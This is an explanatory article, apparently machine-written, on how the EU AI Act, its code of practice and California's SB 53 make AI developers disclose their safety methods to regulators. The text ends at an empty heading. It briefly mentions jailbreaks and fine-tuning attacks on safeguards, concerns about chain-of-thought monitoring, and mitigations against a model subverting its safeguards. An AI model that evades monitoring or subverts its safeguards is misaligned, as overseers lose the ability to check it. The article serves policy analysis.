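# Mandated disclosures to regulators as a source on AI developers' safety methods

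## Why developers' safety methods are hard to establish, and how a disclosure duty works

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of data and can do many kinds of work, such as writing code, answering medical questions or operating other software. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable ones. These models can also help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon, so developers apply safety methods, which are techniques that make a model less likely to cause harm. Legal texts call a safety method applied to a particular model a "mitigation", which means the same as "safeguard".

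Outsiders often cannot tell which of these methods a company uses. Until 2025 they relied almost entirely on what developers chose to publish. Since then, the European Union and California have required the largest developers to describe in writing how they reduce risk, in documents that go partly to the public and partly to an authority. This kind of rule is a disclosure duty, which in its purest form lets a company choose its own methods and requires it only to describe them.

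### Where safety methods enter

Developers build a model in stages and can apply safety methods at almost every one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes these stages, starting with data. Staff collect text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, then clean it and remove duplicates. They can also filter out what they do not want the model to learn, such as instructions for working with dangerous pathogens.

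The next stage is pre-training, in which the model works through billions or trillions of examples. When it makes errors, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

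That happens in post-training, which is mostly fine-tuning. Developers train the base model further on chosen examples, or they have people rate its answers and then reward the model for giving the kind of answer the raters prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In adversarial training, developers write inputs designed to draw out harmful answers (attacks) and train the model to resist them.

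The developer then builds the model into a product and can add classifiers, separate programs that screen what users type and what the model produces. It can also release the product in stages, first to its own staff, then to a few trusted outsiders, then to a small share of users, and then to everyone. After release, it can watch for misuse and update the system.

Each of these safeguards sometimes fails. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note, in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* issued between its yearly editions, that data filtering seems to work better against complex abilities, such as help with weapons development, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Nobody can be sure of catching every harmful document in such a large collection. Attackers who had ten tries still got past the defences of models released up to mid-2025 about half the time. Developers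 therefore combine safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses.

Stacking also makes the individual methods harder to tell apart. Someone who asks a chatbot for nerve-agent instructions and gets nothing useful cannot easily tell whether data filtering left the chemistry out, fine-tuning produced the refusal, or a classifier blocked an answer the model had already written. The difference matters because the safeguards fail in different ways. Someone who downloads the model's weights can run them without the classifier, but would need to do real work to add knowledge the model never acquired.

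### Why developers keep quiet, and what it costs

A full description of a training method helps competitors, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that companies sometimes have to withhold information to protect trade secrets. Legal risk also discourages disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores what AI companies make public, notes that copyright litigation discourages openness about training data and that publishing an account of a model's risks could increase the company's liability.

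Companies also argue that describing a defence helps attackers break it. This argument has some force for the inner workings of a classifier, but much less for a statement of which defences exist. Anthropic and Google have both cited security as a reason for withholding other information, yet both published enough about how they protect model weights from theft to satisfy Wan and colleagues on that point.

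The resulting public record is patchy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers use adversarial training on nearly all leading models, while two other lines of research, interpreting a model's internal computations and proving mathematically that it is safe, have seen little use in products. Researchers have also worked on tools that help human raters judge answers too complex to check unaided, but how much developers use them to train their most advanced models is "not publicly known".

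This gap matters to anyone who funds or does safety research, because a method protects nobody if no developer adopts it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) shows how it could be filled. The paper compares 21 commercial AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, with the academic literature on securing them. Fifteen of the 21 ask the user to approve actions as they come up, and 16 let the user limit what the agent can access. None uses trust labelling, the subject of eight academic papers. The paper attributes this mismatch to production teams finding human participation more reliable than the automated alternatives. Such a count is feasible because users can see approval prompts and permission settings. The same count for data filtering or fine-tuning would need information that only the developers hold.

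Developers seldom identify their safety methods in company statements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of the documents in which developers explain how they manage severe risks, quotes Amazon as "borrowing learnings presented by other academic institutions" at safety conferences, but the passage does not name any method that Amazon borrowed.

### What companies disclose by choice

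The Foundation Model Transparency Index has measured voluntary disclosure since 2023. ("Foundation model" means much the same as "general-purpose model".) The latest edition, from 2025, uses 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. Its researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of those prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public material. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company could then dispute its result. Almost all of this happened before any legal duty could have had much effect, so the scores serve as a baseline.

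The average score was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Much of the fall in the average score from 58 to 41 may come from changes in the Index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, explains that the team made several indicators stricter, and Wan and colleagues count 55 indicators as entirely new and only nine as unchanged. Four companies also entered for the first time, scoring between 14 and 32; the other nine average about 49. The drop in participation is firmer evidence of retreat. In 2024, 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, and in 2025 only 30% did. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published the amount of computation behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

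Fewer companies disclose details of their safety methods as those details become more useful for outside checking. Eight of the 13 companies list the mitigations they applied in post-training. Five match those mitigations to particular risks, and without this information an outside tester cannot know what a given safeguard is supposed to prevent. Three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) publish tests of how well their mitigations work. No company releases the code and prompts that would let others repeat such tests. Eight companies also describe how they prevent theft of the model's weights, but these security mitigations protect the model from intruders and don't affect what it does for its users.

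Even a perfect score on these indicators would leave a lot unknown, because they cover which mitigations a company applied in post-training and whether those mitigations worked, but not how the company built them.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, and much less on industry-wide pressures. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can reveal nearly everything and stay in business, but it is weaker evidence about frontier companies. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which want assurances about what they are buying. It also said its model cost about $10 million, while a leading system costs hundreds of millions. Rivals have far more to gain from the details of a leading system.

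Companies can withdraw what they offer voluntarily. According to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), an outside review found that the leading developers had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

### The parts of a disclosure duty

A law can set a minimum for what developers must disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. The statute therefore lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies some power to verify their claims. Whether such a law reveals anything about safety methods depends on a few drafting choices.

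The drafters must first decide whom to cover. Both the EU and California use the number of arithmetic operations used in training as a rough measure of a model's capability. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives 10^25 operations as the threshold above which the EU presumes "systemic risk" and adds further duties. California's threshold is 10^26, and its fullest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Such thresholds are easy to apply but crude, since a model just below one may be as dangerous as a model just above it. The Commission is reviewing its threshold.

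A law can also require a standing document on the company's general approach, a report on each model, or both, and it can specify the contents in detail or leave them to the company. For safety methods, this choice probably matters most. A company can satisfy a duty to describe its "approach" to mitigation with a page of generalities, but not a duty to name every safeguard and the risk each one addresses. SB 53 is relatively permissive. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) observed that it prescribes no particular standard for the disclosures.

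A disclosure may go to the public, a regulator or both. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that companies should decide whom a disclosure is for, and which decisions it should inform, before deciding what goes in it. The same applies to lawmakers. A regulator that can keep information confidential can ask for details that no company would make public, but a confidential filing doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whether anyone uses a published technique.

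How much the public sees depends on the redaction rules. Most disclosure duties let a company redact trade secrets and details whose release would weaken security. Stricter ones, such as SB 53, require the company to mark and justify each redaction, so readers know that something is missing. Filings made in confidence may also be exempt from public-records laws, in which case the public cannot obtain them by request.

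The last part of a disclosure duty is the penalty. Failing to publish and publishing something false need different treatment, because anyone can see that a company has published nothing, while catching a false statement about a safeguard takes someone who knows the truth, such as an employee, an outside tester or an official with the power to demand records. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Its maximum civil penalty is $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier draft.

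### Three levels of detail

Two companies can meet the same duty and tell their readers very different amounts. A scale of three levels makes the difference easier to state. It is this reference's own device, and neither the AI Act nor SB 53 contains it. Suppose that a developer has removed dangerous biology from its training data. It might report this in any of the following ways (the wording is invented):

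| Level | What the reader learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer addressed a risk | "We assessed the risk that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and reduced it to an acceptable level." |
| 2 | The kind of safeguard | "We filtered material on dangerous pathogens out of the pre-training data." |
| 3 | How the developer built it | "Virologists labelled a sample of papers. We trained a classifier on the labels, ran it over every document, deleted those above a cut-off score and sent borderline cases to specialists." |

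None of these entries shows that the filter worked, so evidence of effect, meaning test results or stated limits, needs a separate record. The developer might report that the filtered model did no better than guessing on a test of laboratory problem-solving, or admit that a modest amount of further training restores the missing knowledge. Either statement could accompany any of the three levels, because a company can publish strong results for a safeguard it only names, or fully describe one that nobody has tested.

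The level a reader needs depends on the question. Level 2 is enough to learn that data filtering is used in practice at all. Learning which published technique a developer uses usually takes level 3. An official deciding whether a model is safe to release may care more about the test results. The eight companies that list their mitigations in the Index reach level 2, and three of them add evidence of the mitigations' effects. Amazon's remark about borrowed learnings does not reach level 2.

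The main legal duties took effect in this order:

- **2 August 2025:** the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply in the EU.
- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 comes into force in California.
- **2 August 2026:** the EU's powers to enforce those duties begin, including penalties for companies that do not comply.

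## Technical documentation under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to write three documents about it: a technical file that regulators can request, a shorter set of information for companies that build products on the model, and a public summary of the training data. The technical file should contain far more about safety methods than the other two, but the public cannot see it.

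The Act calls these companies "providers". The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train. The EU presumes systemic risk at 100 times that amount, so the basic duties apply to many companies besides the few at the frontier.

### The technical file

Article 53(1)(a) requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested the model and what their evaluations found, according to the consolidated text of July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 53*. Providers must keep this documentation up to date and supply it on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

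Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. Its first section applies to every provider and mostly covers plain facts such as the model's size, licence and energy use. Two items relate to safety methods. The first, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, covers "training methodologies and techniques", the key design choices with "the rationale and assumptions made", and what the model is "designed to optimise for".

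Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a training technique, and rewarding refusals is a choice about what to optimise. On a natural reading, the provider must therefore include safety training in the file, along with the reasons for it. This is level 2 on the scale of detail, since the provider has to name the kind of safeguard, and the reasons add to that. But this item doesn't mention safety, so a provider could describe its fine-tuning only as a way of making the model follow instructions.

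The second item covers training data, including curation methods such as "cleaning, filtering, etc." and measures to detect unsuitable sources. This item is also level 2. How much it reveals about safety depends on what "unsuitable" means, because a high-quality source, such as a virology journal, may still contain dangerous information.

These documentation requirements apply "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". Under this wording, a small company can keep a short file, and the AI Office can argue for expecting more from a frontier developer.

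### What the Act adds for models with systemic risk

The second section of Annex XI applies only to models with systemic risk. The first of its three items requires providers to describe their evaluations in detail, including the results, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. The results are evidence of how well safety methods work, but usually only of their combined effect on the whole model. For example, a low score on a test of weapons knowledge doesn't show whether data filtering or refusal training caused it.

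The next item is the most relevant to safety methods. Where applicable, the provider must describe in detail its measures for adversarial testing by its own staff or by outsiders. The item also lists "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developer intends.

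The sentence is ungrammatical, and it could require a description of the adaptations themselves or only of the measures for carrying them out. It is the only place in the Act's two documentation annexes that mentions alignment. The word "detailed" suggests level 3, how the safeguard was built, because "we fine-tuned the model to refuse harmful requests" would hardly be a detailed description. But the Annex doesn't define the word, so a provider could argue for less.

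The last item, again where applicable, is a detailed description of the system's architecture that explains how its software components "build or feed into each other". A classifier that screens users' messages is one such component, so the description should reveal that it exists and where it fits in the system (level 2), though not how the company trained it.

Article 55(1), as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track, document and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack. The article expressly requires them to document the adversarial tests and the incidents, but not the mitigations. On its own, it would provide evidence of how well safeguards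 work but no description of them. Those descriptions depend on Annex XI and a voluntary code that adds detail to it.

### What companies building on the model receive

A company that builds a medical assistant on someone else's model has good reason to ask what the model refuses to discuss and how reliably it refuses. Article 53(1)(b) entitles such "downstream" companies to enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations of the general-purpose AI ...".

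The minimum list in the European Commission's *Annex XII* is thin. It covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, formats, licence and technical requirements. It omits the training techniques and design reasons that regulators can ask for, and it has no item on safeguards. The closest item is the curation of training data, which might reach level 2 for filtering. An acceptable use policy lists what users must not do, and a company can write one without building anything to enforce it.

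A downstream company could still argue that it needs more information. If a safeguard wrongly blocks questions about drug overdoses, that is a limitation of the model, and a medical developer needs to know about it.

### The Model Documentation Form

In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that providers may follow to show that they meet these duties. Providers that don't follow it must show compliance by other adequate means. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form with fields for the information required by the first section of Annex XI and all of Annex XII. Signatories must record everything the form covers but may use their own format.

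Each box has crosses showing who may receive the answer. These are the fields most relevant to safety methods, with the level of detail that a conscientious answer would probably reach:

| Field | What the provider describes | Suggested length | Recipients | Likely level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training process | Main stages, techniques and what the model is designed to optimise for | 400 words | AI Office, national authorities | 2 |
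| Decision rationale | How and why it made key design choices in training | 200 words | AI Office, national authorities | 2, with reasons |
| Obtaining and selecting data | Selection, annotation and any generation of synthetic data | 300 words | AI Office, national authorities | 2 |
| Data curation | Cleaning, filtering and other processing | 300 words | AI Office, national authorities, downstream companies | 2 |
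| Unsuitable data sources | Methods to detect illegal content, abusive images, unlawfully used personal data and the like | 400 words | AI Office, national authorities | 2 or 3 |
| Identifiable biases | Methods to address biases in the data | 200 words | AI Office, national authorities | 2 |

The suggested lengths explain most of these grades. A provider has about 600 words to describe all of its training and the reasons behind it, and safety training is only one part. The form's sample answer mentions post-training on human preferences "to align the model with human values and make it more useful". A reader would learn that the company used human feedback, but not what the raters rewarded or which risks the company had in mind.

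The exception is unsuitable data, which gets 400 words, as many as the entire training process and enough to explain how a filter works. The examples all concern illegal or abusive material and personal data, but the list is open-ended. A developer that removed pathogen research could therefore report it there, though the instructions don't clearly require it to. Downstream companies receive the answer about data curation, where the example given is filtering out advertisements, but not the answer about unsuitable sources.

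The AI Office and national authorities receive the same text in all six fields, but the numbers they receive differ. For instance, the AI Office gets the model's parameter count and training compute to at least two significant figures, while national authorities get a range for the parameter count and an order of magnitude for the training compute.

The form has no field for classifiers, refusal training or tests of safeguards. These fall under the second section of Annex XI, which another part of the code covers. Measure 10.1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires signatories with systemic-risk models to keep "a detailed description of the safety mitigations implemented". It also requires similar descriptions of the model's architecture, its evaluations and, as far as signatories know, how it fits into larger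 systems. The measure has no suggested word count. It is the clearest requirement for level 3 in any of these texts, although it too leaves "detailed" undefined.

Measure 10.1 of the code may also be narrower than Annex XI of the Act, since Annex XI covers alignment in general and the measure covers "safety mitigations". A company might class some of its alignment training as product improvement and leave it out of the description. Following the code would not necessarily protect that company, because doing so is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

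### What "on request" means

Both chapters of the code require signatories to keep these documents ready, but not to submit them unless asked. (The Model Report, which signatories give the AI Office for each systemic-risk model, is a separate document.) Each company publishes a contact address through which the AI Office can request parts of the file. The request states its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only items strictly necessary for the AI Office's task at that time. The company then supplies the latest version by the deadline in the request.

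Article 53 of the Act lists national authorities alongside the AI Office as recipients of technical documentation, but the code routes their requests through the AI Office. This gives them a weaker position than the Act's wording might suggest. The requests typically come from an authority checking a high-risk product, such as software for screening job applicants, that its maker built on another company's model.

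Downstream companies can get documentation more easily, at least in principle. Signatories must give them their share of it without being asked, and must normally answer a request for further necessary information within 14 days.

The fullest account of a model's safeguards may therefore never leave the company that wrote it. An official can't browse ten developers' files to see which of them filter biology data, because each request needs its own justification. Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could not compel anyone to hand over a file. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information among the enforcement actions that could not begin before that date.

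Signatories must keep earlier versions of the form's contents, and the Measure 10.1 descriptions, for ten years after a model reaches the market. If a safeguard fails in 2030, an investigator could therefore ask for what the company wrote about it at launch. Article 78's confidentiality duties apply to whatever officials obtain.

The code also encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the documentation, but this has produced little so far. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, an early review of compliance, found that the French developer Mistral had published a section on training data, under one of the form's headings, with far less detail than the Commission's template for public summaries requires.

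### The public summary of training content

Of the three documents, only the summary of training content under Article 53(1)(d) is public. Providers must use a template that the European Commission designed mainly for people with legal rights in the data, such as authors whose books a company may have copied. The *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains that the Commission deliberately protected "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models", which rules out level 3.

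The template's only compulsory question about removing harmful material covers content that is illegal under EU law, such as child sexual abuse images and terrorist material. Virology textbooks are legal, so a developer that removes them from its data to make the model safer can mention this in optional fields but doesn't have to. Providers also report the size of their data after processing, so nobody can work out how much a filter removed.

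Readers can learn slightly more about alignment from the summary, which must cover data from every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. The template has places to describe feedback from other AI models and from people, so a careful answer would reveal whether a developer trains its model on AI feedback, which is level 2. But providers need not name the AI models they use to clean data, so they can leave out the classifier behind a safety filter.

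OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model went on sale in the EU, is a seven-page example of how a frontier developer fills in this template. OpenAI describes the text data as "curated and filtered for quality and safety", uses similar phrases for images, audio and video, and lists "safety filtering" among the steps it applied to public datasets. This barely reaches level 2, because OpenAI discloses only that it filtered its data and that safety was one reason. It doesn't specify whether the filter targeted weapons, pornography or something else, and it gives no evidence of the filter's effect.

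OpenAI is no more definite about illegal content. It says its measures "may include" keyword rules, matching against digital fingerprints of known files, and classifiers, which leaves open whether it used any of them on this model. It also says that other AI models "may" have generated synthetic data for purposes including safety. OpenAI wrote "N/A" in the optional box for other information about data processing, where it could have described a filter for dangerous biology.

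Other companies write in a similar way. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, criticizes Microsoft for writing that it "may use" certain methods against illegal content. In the same section of its summary for Grok, xAI described no relevant measures and did not mention removing child abuse material. The researchers also had trouble finding the summaries. OpenAI had put its own on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

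The lab grades each summary with the method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). In the lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, the summary for GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The only summary with two A+ grades comes from Pleias, a small French developer. The grades mostly measure what a rights holder could do with a summary, so a high grade wouldn't show that a company had explained its safety filtering.

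Enforcement seems to have led providers to publish documents. In March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had yet to publish any summaries in the required form, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026). By 7 August, five days after the AI Office gained the power to fine companies, the lab had found 39 summaries from all providers. Its list has since grown to 80. The lab also lists 46 models that it believes still lack a summary.

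### Open models and older models

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use, do not have to prepare the technical file or the information for downstream companies. The exemption does not apply if the model has systemic risk, and it does not cover the public summary.

Developers of open models below the systemic-risk threshold have to write only one of the three documents, the public summary, presumably because anyone can examine an open model directly. The summary contains the least information about safeguards, and direct examination only partly makes up for this. A researcher with the weights can test what the model knows but can't easily tell which safeguard is responsible for the result.

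Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Amendments to the Act in July 2026 delayed some of its other duties but, as *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes, rolled back nothing already in force. In *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the law firm Wilson Sonsini still advised clients to check which of their models qualified for the extra time. Providers of older models may also leave gaps in the public summary where information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to recover, as long as they identify and justify the gaps. Companies that kept poor records of how they filtered data in 2023 may therefore never have to reconstruct them.

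## The Model Report in the EU code of practice

A developer that has signed the code of practice must send the AI Office a Model Report on each of its models with systemic risk, without waiting for a request. By contrast, it may go years without being asked for its technical file. The Model Report has to cover every safety mitigation the developer applied, so officials should learn more about safeguards from it than from anything else they receive without asking.

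The Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments for managing systemic risk. Commitment 7 covers the Model Report. Signatories must always consider four risks: attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. They must also look for others, such as risks to public mental health. The chapter doesn't cover safeguards against lesser problems, so a developer that trains its model not to give bad tax advice probably doesn't have to mention that training.

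### Drafting the report

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in the EU on 1 March 2027. It first needs a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document that defines tiers of risk and outlines the safeguards the developer would need at each tier. It can use a public-domain template from METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

The Model Report begins with a description of the model. Measure 7.1 requires only a "high-level description" of the training method and data, along with how they differ from those of the developer's other models. Such a description might reach level 2, but a developer could also write it without mentioning safety.

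The developer must also specify which principles it intends the model to follow, which of them take priority, and which topics the model should refuse to discuss. Officials can learn from this what the developer wanted from its refusal training, but not how it did the training or whether it worked. The report must also include the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user types anything. If these instructions ban discussion of nerve agents, officials can read that safeguard in full, whereas they get only descriptions of other safeguards.

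If a model comes in several versions, the report covers how their safeguards differ. For example, a company might give vetted biologists a version that refuses fewer requests. Coverage of these differences may be weak in practice. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the research institute GovAI in October 2026, found that evaluations had mostly focused on the standard public version and covered such "trusted access" programmes less consistently.

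To justify releasing the model, the developer must meet the requirements of Measure 7.2. These include a "detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for people getting around the safeguards. The developer must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its argument would fail, and explain how it decided to release the model. For example, it might argue that classifiers block nearly all requests for help with pathogens, and that this would no longer hold if someone published a reliable way past them. An official would learn from this argument which safeguards the developer is relying on, which a plain list of safeguards wouldn't reveal.

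The developer sets its own standard for what is acceptable. If it has signed the code, it must justify its criteria in the framework and explain in the Model Report why it went ahead. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that a model's safety depends partly on decisions about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels providers to disclose these as decisions. The claim about disclosure is too strong for companies that have signed the code, though a decision to stop testing might appear only in the internal records that they keep in case the AI Office asks.

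### Test results and outside evaluators

Measure 7.3 requires the developer to report all evaluation results that help officials understand the systemic risks, and to explain how it ran and scored each test. The developer must also compare the risks when its safeguards are in place with the risks when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities, for example by giving it tools and more computing time. This comparison is evidence only of the safeguards' combined effect.

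For each relevant evaluation, the developer includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection prevents the developer from choosing flattering examples, but five samples can miss a problem. If a model gives a dangerous answer 10% of the time, there is about a 59% chance (0.9^5) that five samples will contain no dangerous answer. The AI Office would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. It can ask for more samples, and the developer must then supply a sufficient number.

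The report already gives the overall scores, so the samples are mainly useful for checking the scoring. An official can read an answer that the developer counted as a refusal and see whether the model withheld anything.

Under Measure 7.4, the Model Report also includes any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings. Measure 3.5 separately gives outside evaluators access to models after release. A developer that used no outside evaluators must show either that its model is no riskier than an earlier one or that it searched early and found nobody qualified. What "qualified" should mean is still under discussion, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* records a workshop the AI Office held on the question.

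Outside evaluators matter because the developer writes almost everything else in the report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. The groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including the evaluation results.

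The last part of the report, under Measure 7.5, covers anything about the model that changes the wider risk picture. One example in the code is a chain of thought (the working text a model writes before it answers) that humans find harder to read. This matters for safeguards because developers can monitor that text for signs of trouble. According to Uuk, the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, so officials evidently wanted more information about this than they had.

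### Every safeguard and its limits

Measure 7.3(2) is the key provision for learning which safety methods developers use. It requires a description of "all safety mitigations implemented", how they satisfy the standard in Measure 5.1, and their limitations.

The word "all" lets the AI Office draw conclusions from omissions. If a report covers refusal training and classifiers but not data filtering, the AI Office can infer that the developer either didn't filter its data or didn't regard the filter as a safety mitigation. It couldn't infer this from a voluntary document, because the company may have left the method out for other reasons. The Model Report should therefore reach level 2 for every safeguard against systemic risk.

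Measure 5.1 gives eight examples of what counts:

1. Filtering and cleaning training data, including data that could give the model bad habits.
2. Monitoring and filtering what goes into the model and what comes out.
3. Changing the model's behaviour, for example by fine-tuning it to refuse certain requests.
4. Staging access, for example by starting with vetted users or holding back the weights at first.
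5. Offering tools that others can use to reduce the risks from the model.
6. Techniques that give high-assurance, quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour.
7. Techniques for making groups of AI agents safe, such as identifying each model or monitoring incidents.
8. Other emerging methods, such as making chains of thought more transparent or stopping a model from subverting its other safeguards.

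A signatory doesn't have to use any of these. The first four are familiar from current products, while the sixth is closer to a research aim. The list is most useful as a guide to what belongs in the report. For instance, because the list includes staged access, a developer would struggle to argue that it is a business decision the report can leave out.

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be appropriate, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The code mentions two kinds of attack, jailbreaking, in which someone words a request so that the model answers when it should refuse, and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone trains the model further to remove its refusals. How robust safeguards must be depends partly on how the developer releases the model. A developer that publishes the weights can't count on classifiers, and its other safeguards need to survive further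 training.

It is hard to explain how a safeguard meets this standard without explaining something about how it works. To show that its classifier catches disguised requests, a developer might describe the disguises it used in training, which would be level 3. But it could instead present good test results without describing how it built the classifier. The code's wording suggests that the lower level is enough. Measure 7.1 requires a "high-level description" of training, Measure 7.3(2) "a description" of safeguards, and Measure 10.1 a "detailed description" of them. The drafters presumably chose these three phrases on purpose, so the Model Report probably needs less than a full account of how the developer built each safeguard.

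The chapter is more demanding about evidence that safeguards work. Samwald and colleagues require developers to test their safeguards, including under attack, and to test them more thoroughly the more the decision to release depends on them. For example, a classifier that is the main reason for judging a model safe to release needs more testing than one that serves as a backup. Developers must also consider whether anyone has already bypassed a safeguard and how likely its effectiveness is to change.

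The code lets developers choose the format of this information, and the results are hard to compare. GovAI found that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk. Its priorities for reform include reporting how well safeguards perform against biological misuse and using a standard format to report how much a model helps someone with biological work. The code also lets smaller companies give less detail where their size requires it.

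The duty to report limitations may produce information that appears nowhere else, since a developer has little reason to publicise the weaknesses of its safeguards. The code's example is that training a model on instances of bad behaviour can make that behaviour harder to identify later. A developer that has trained its model this way should therefore warn officials that a clean test result is weaker evidence than it seems.

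### Plans for the next six months

Under Measure 7.3(4), the developer describes, at a high level, the techniques it intends to use to develop the model over the next six months, how future versions may differ, and any new or substantially updated safeguards it intends to add. If a company plans to start filtering biology data, officials might learn this well before a model trained that way exists.

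These plans don't bind the developer. Signatories can expect the AI Office to treat information about future developments as subject to change, and the plans need only be "high-level", so they can be vague. Still, an official can compare the plans in one report with the safeguards in the next and ask what happened to any method the company announced but never used.

### The file behind the report

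The full account of how a developer built its safeguards belongs in the Measure 10.1 documentation, which the AI Office sees only on request. The Model Report makes that request much easier to write, because an official who has read, for example, that a developer filtered its biology data knows what to ask for.

Measure 10.1 also requires a signatory that relies on a particular best practice, or on something more advanced, to keep track of why it chose it. These reasons could be more revealing to a researcher than the description of the safeguard, because they might show why a company picked one published technique over another. The company doesn't have to collect them in one place until the AI Office asks, so the quality of its answer will depend on how well it kept its records.

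### Delivery and updates

For the imaginary release on 1 March 2027, the main dates would be as follows, ignoring public holidays:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 February | Outside evaluators begin, if they are to have 20 business days, the minimum that the code gives as appropriate for most evaluations |
| 15 February | Last day for the developer to approve its framework, which the AI Office must receive within five business days of approval |
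| 1 March | Release; the AI Office receives the Model Report, or an interim report if it accepts a delay |
| 22 March | Last day for the full report after a delay |
| 1 September | Updated report due, if the model is still among the developer's most capable |

Measure 7.7 allows redactions only where national security laws require them. The AI Office therefore receives trade secrets that a company could cut from a public document. The Office doesn't have to approve the report, and the developer can release the model without waiting for a reply.

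A company can delay its full Model Report by up to 15 business days only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The interim report must include the justification for release and any changes to the wider risk picture, but it need not include the list of safeguards under Measure 7.3(2). The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before officials know everything the developer did to make it safe. The justification must be "detailed", so it would presumably mention the most important safeguards.

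Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. For example, further training may have made the model more capable, or the model may have been involved in a serious incident, which the developer must also report separately under Commitment 9. If the developer is changing the model deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the change. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish it, and then five business days to give the AI Office the approved update.

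A company must update its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. It can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model is no riskier than an earlier one. Each update includes a log of what changed and why. Over a few years, these logs could show when a developer adopted, strengthened or dropped a safeguard.

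### What the public receives

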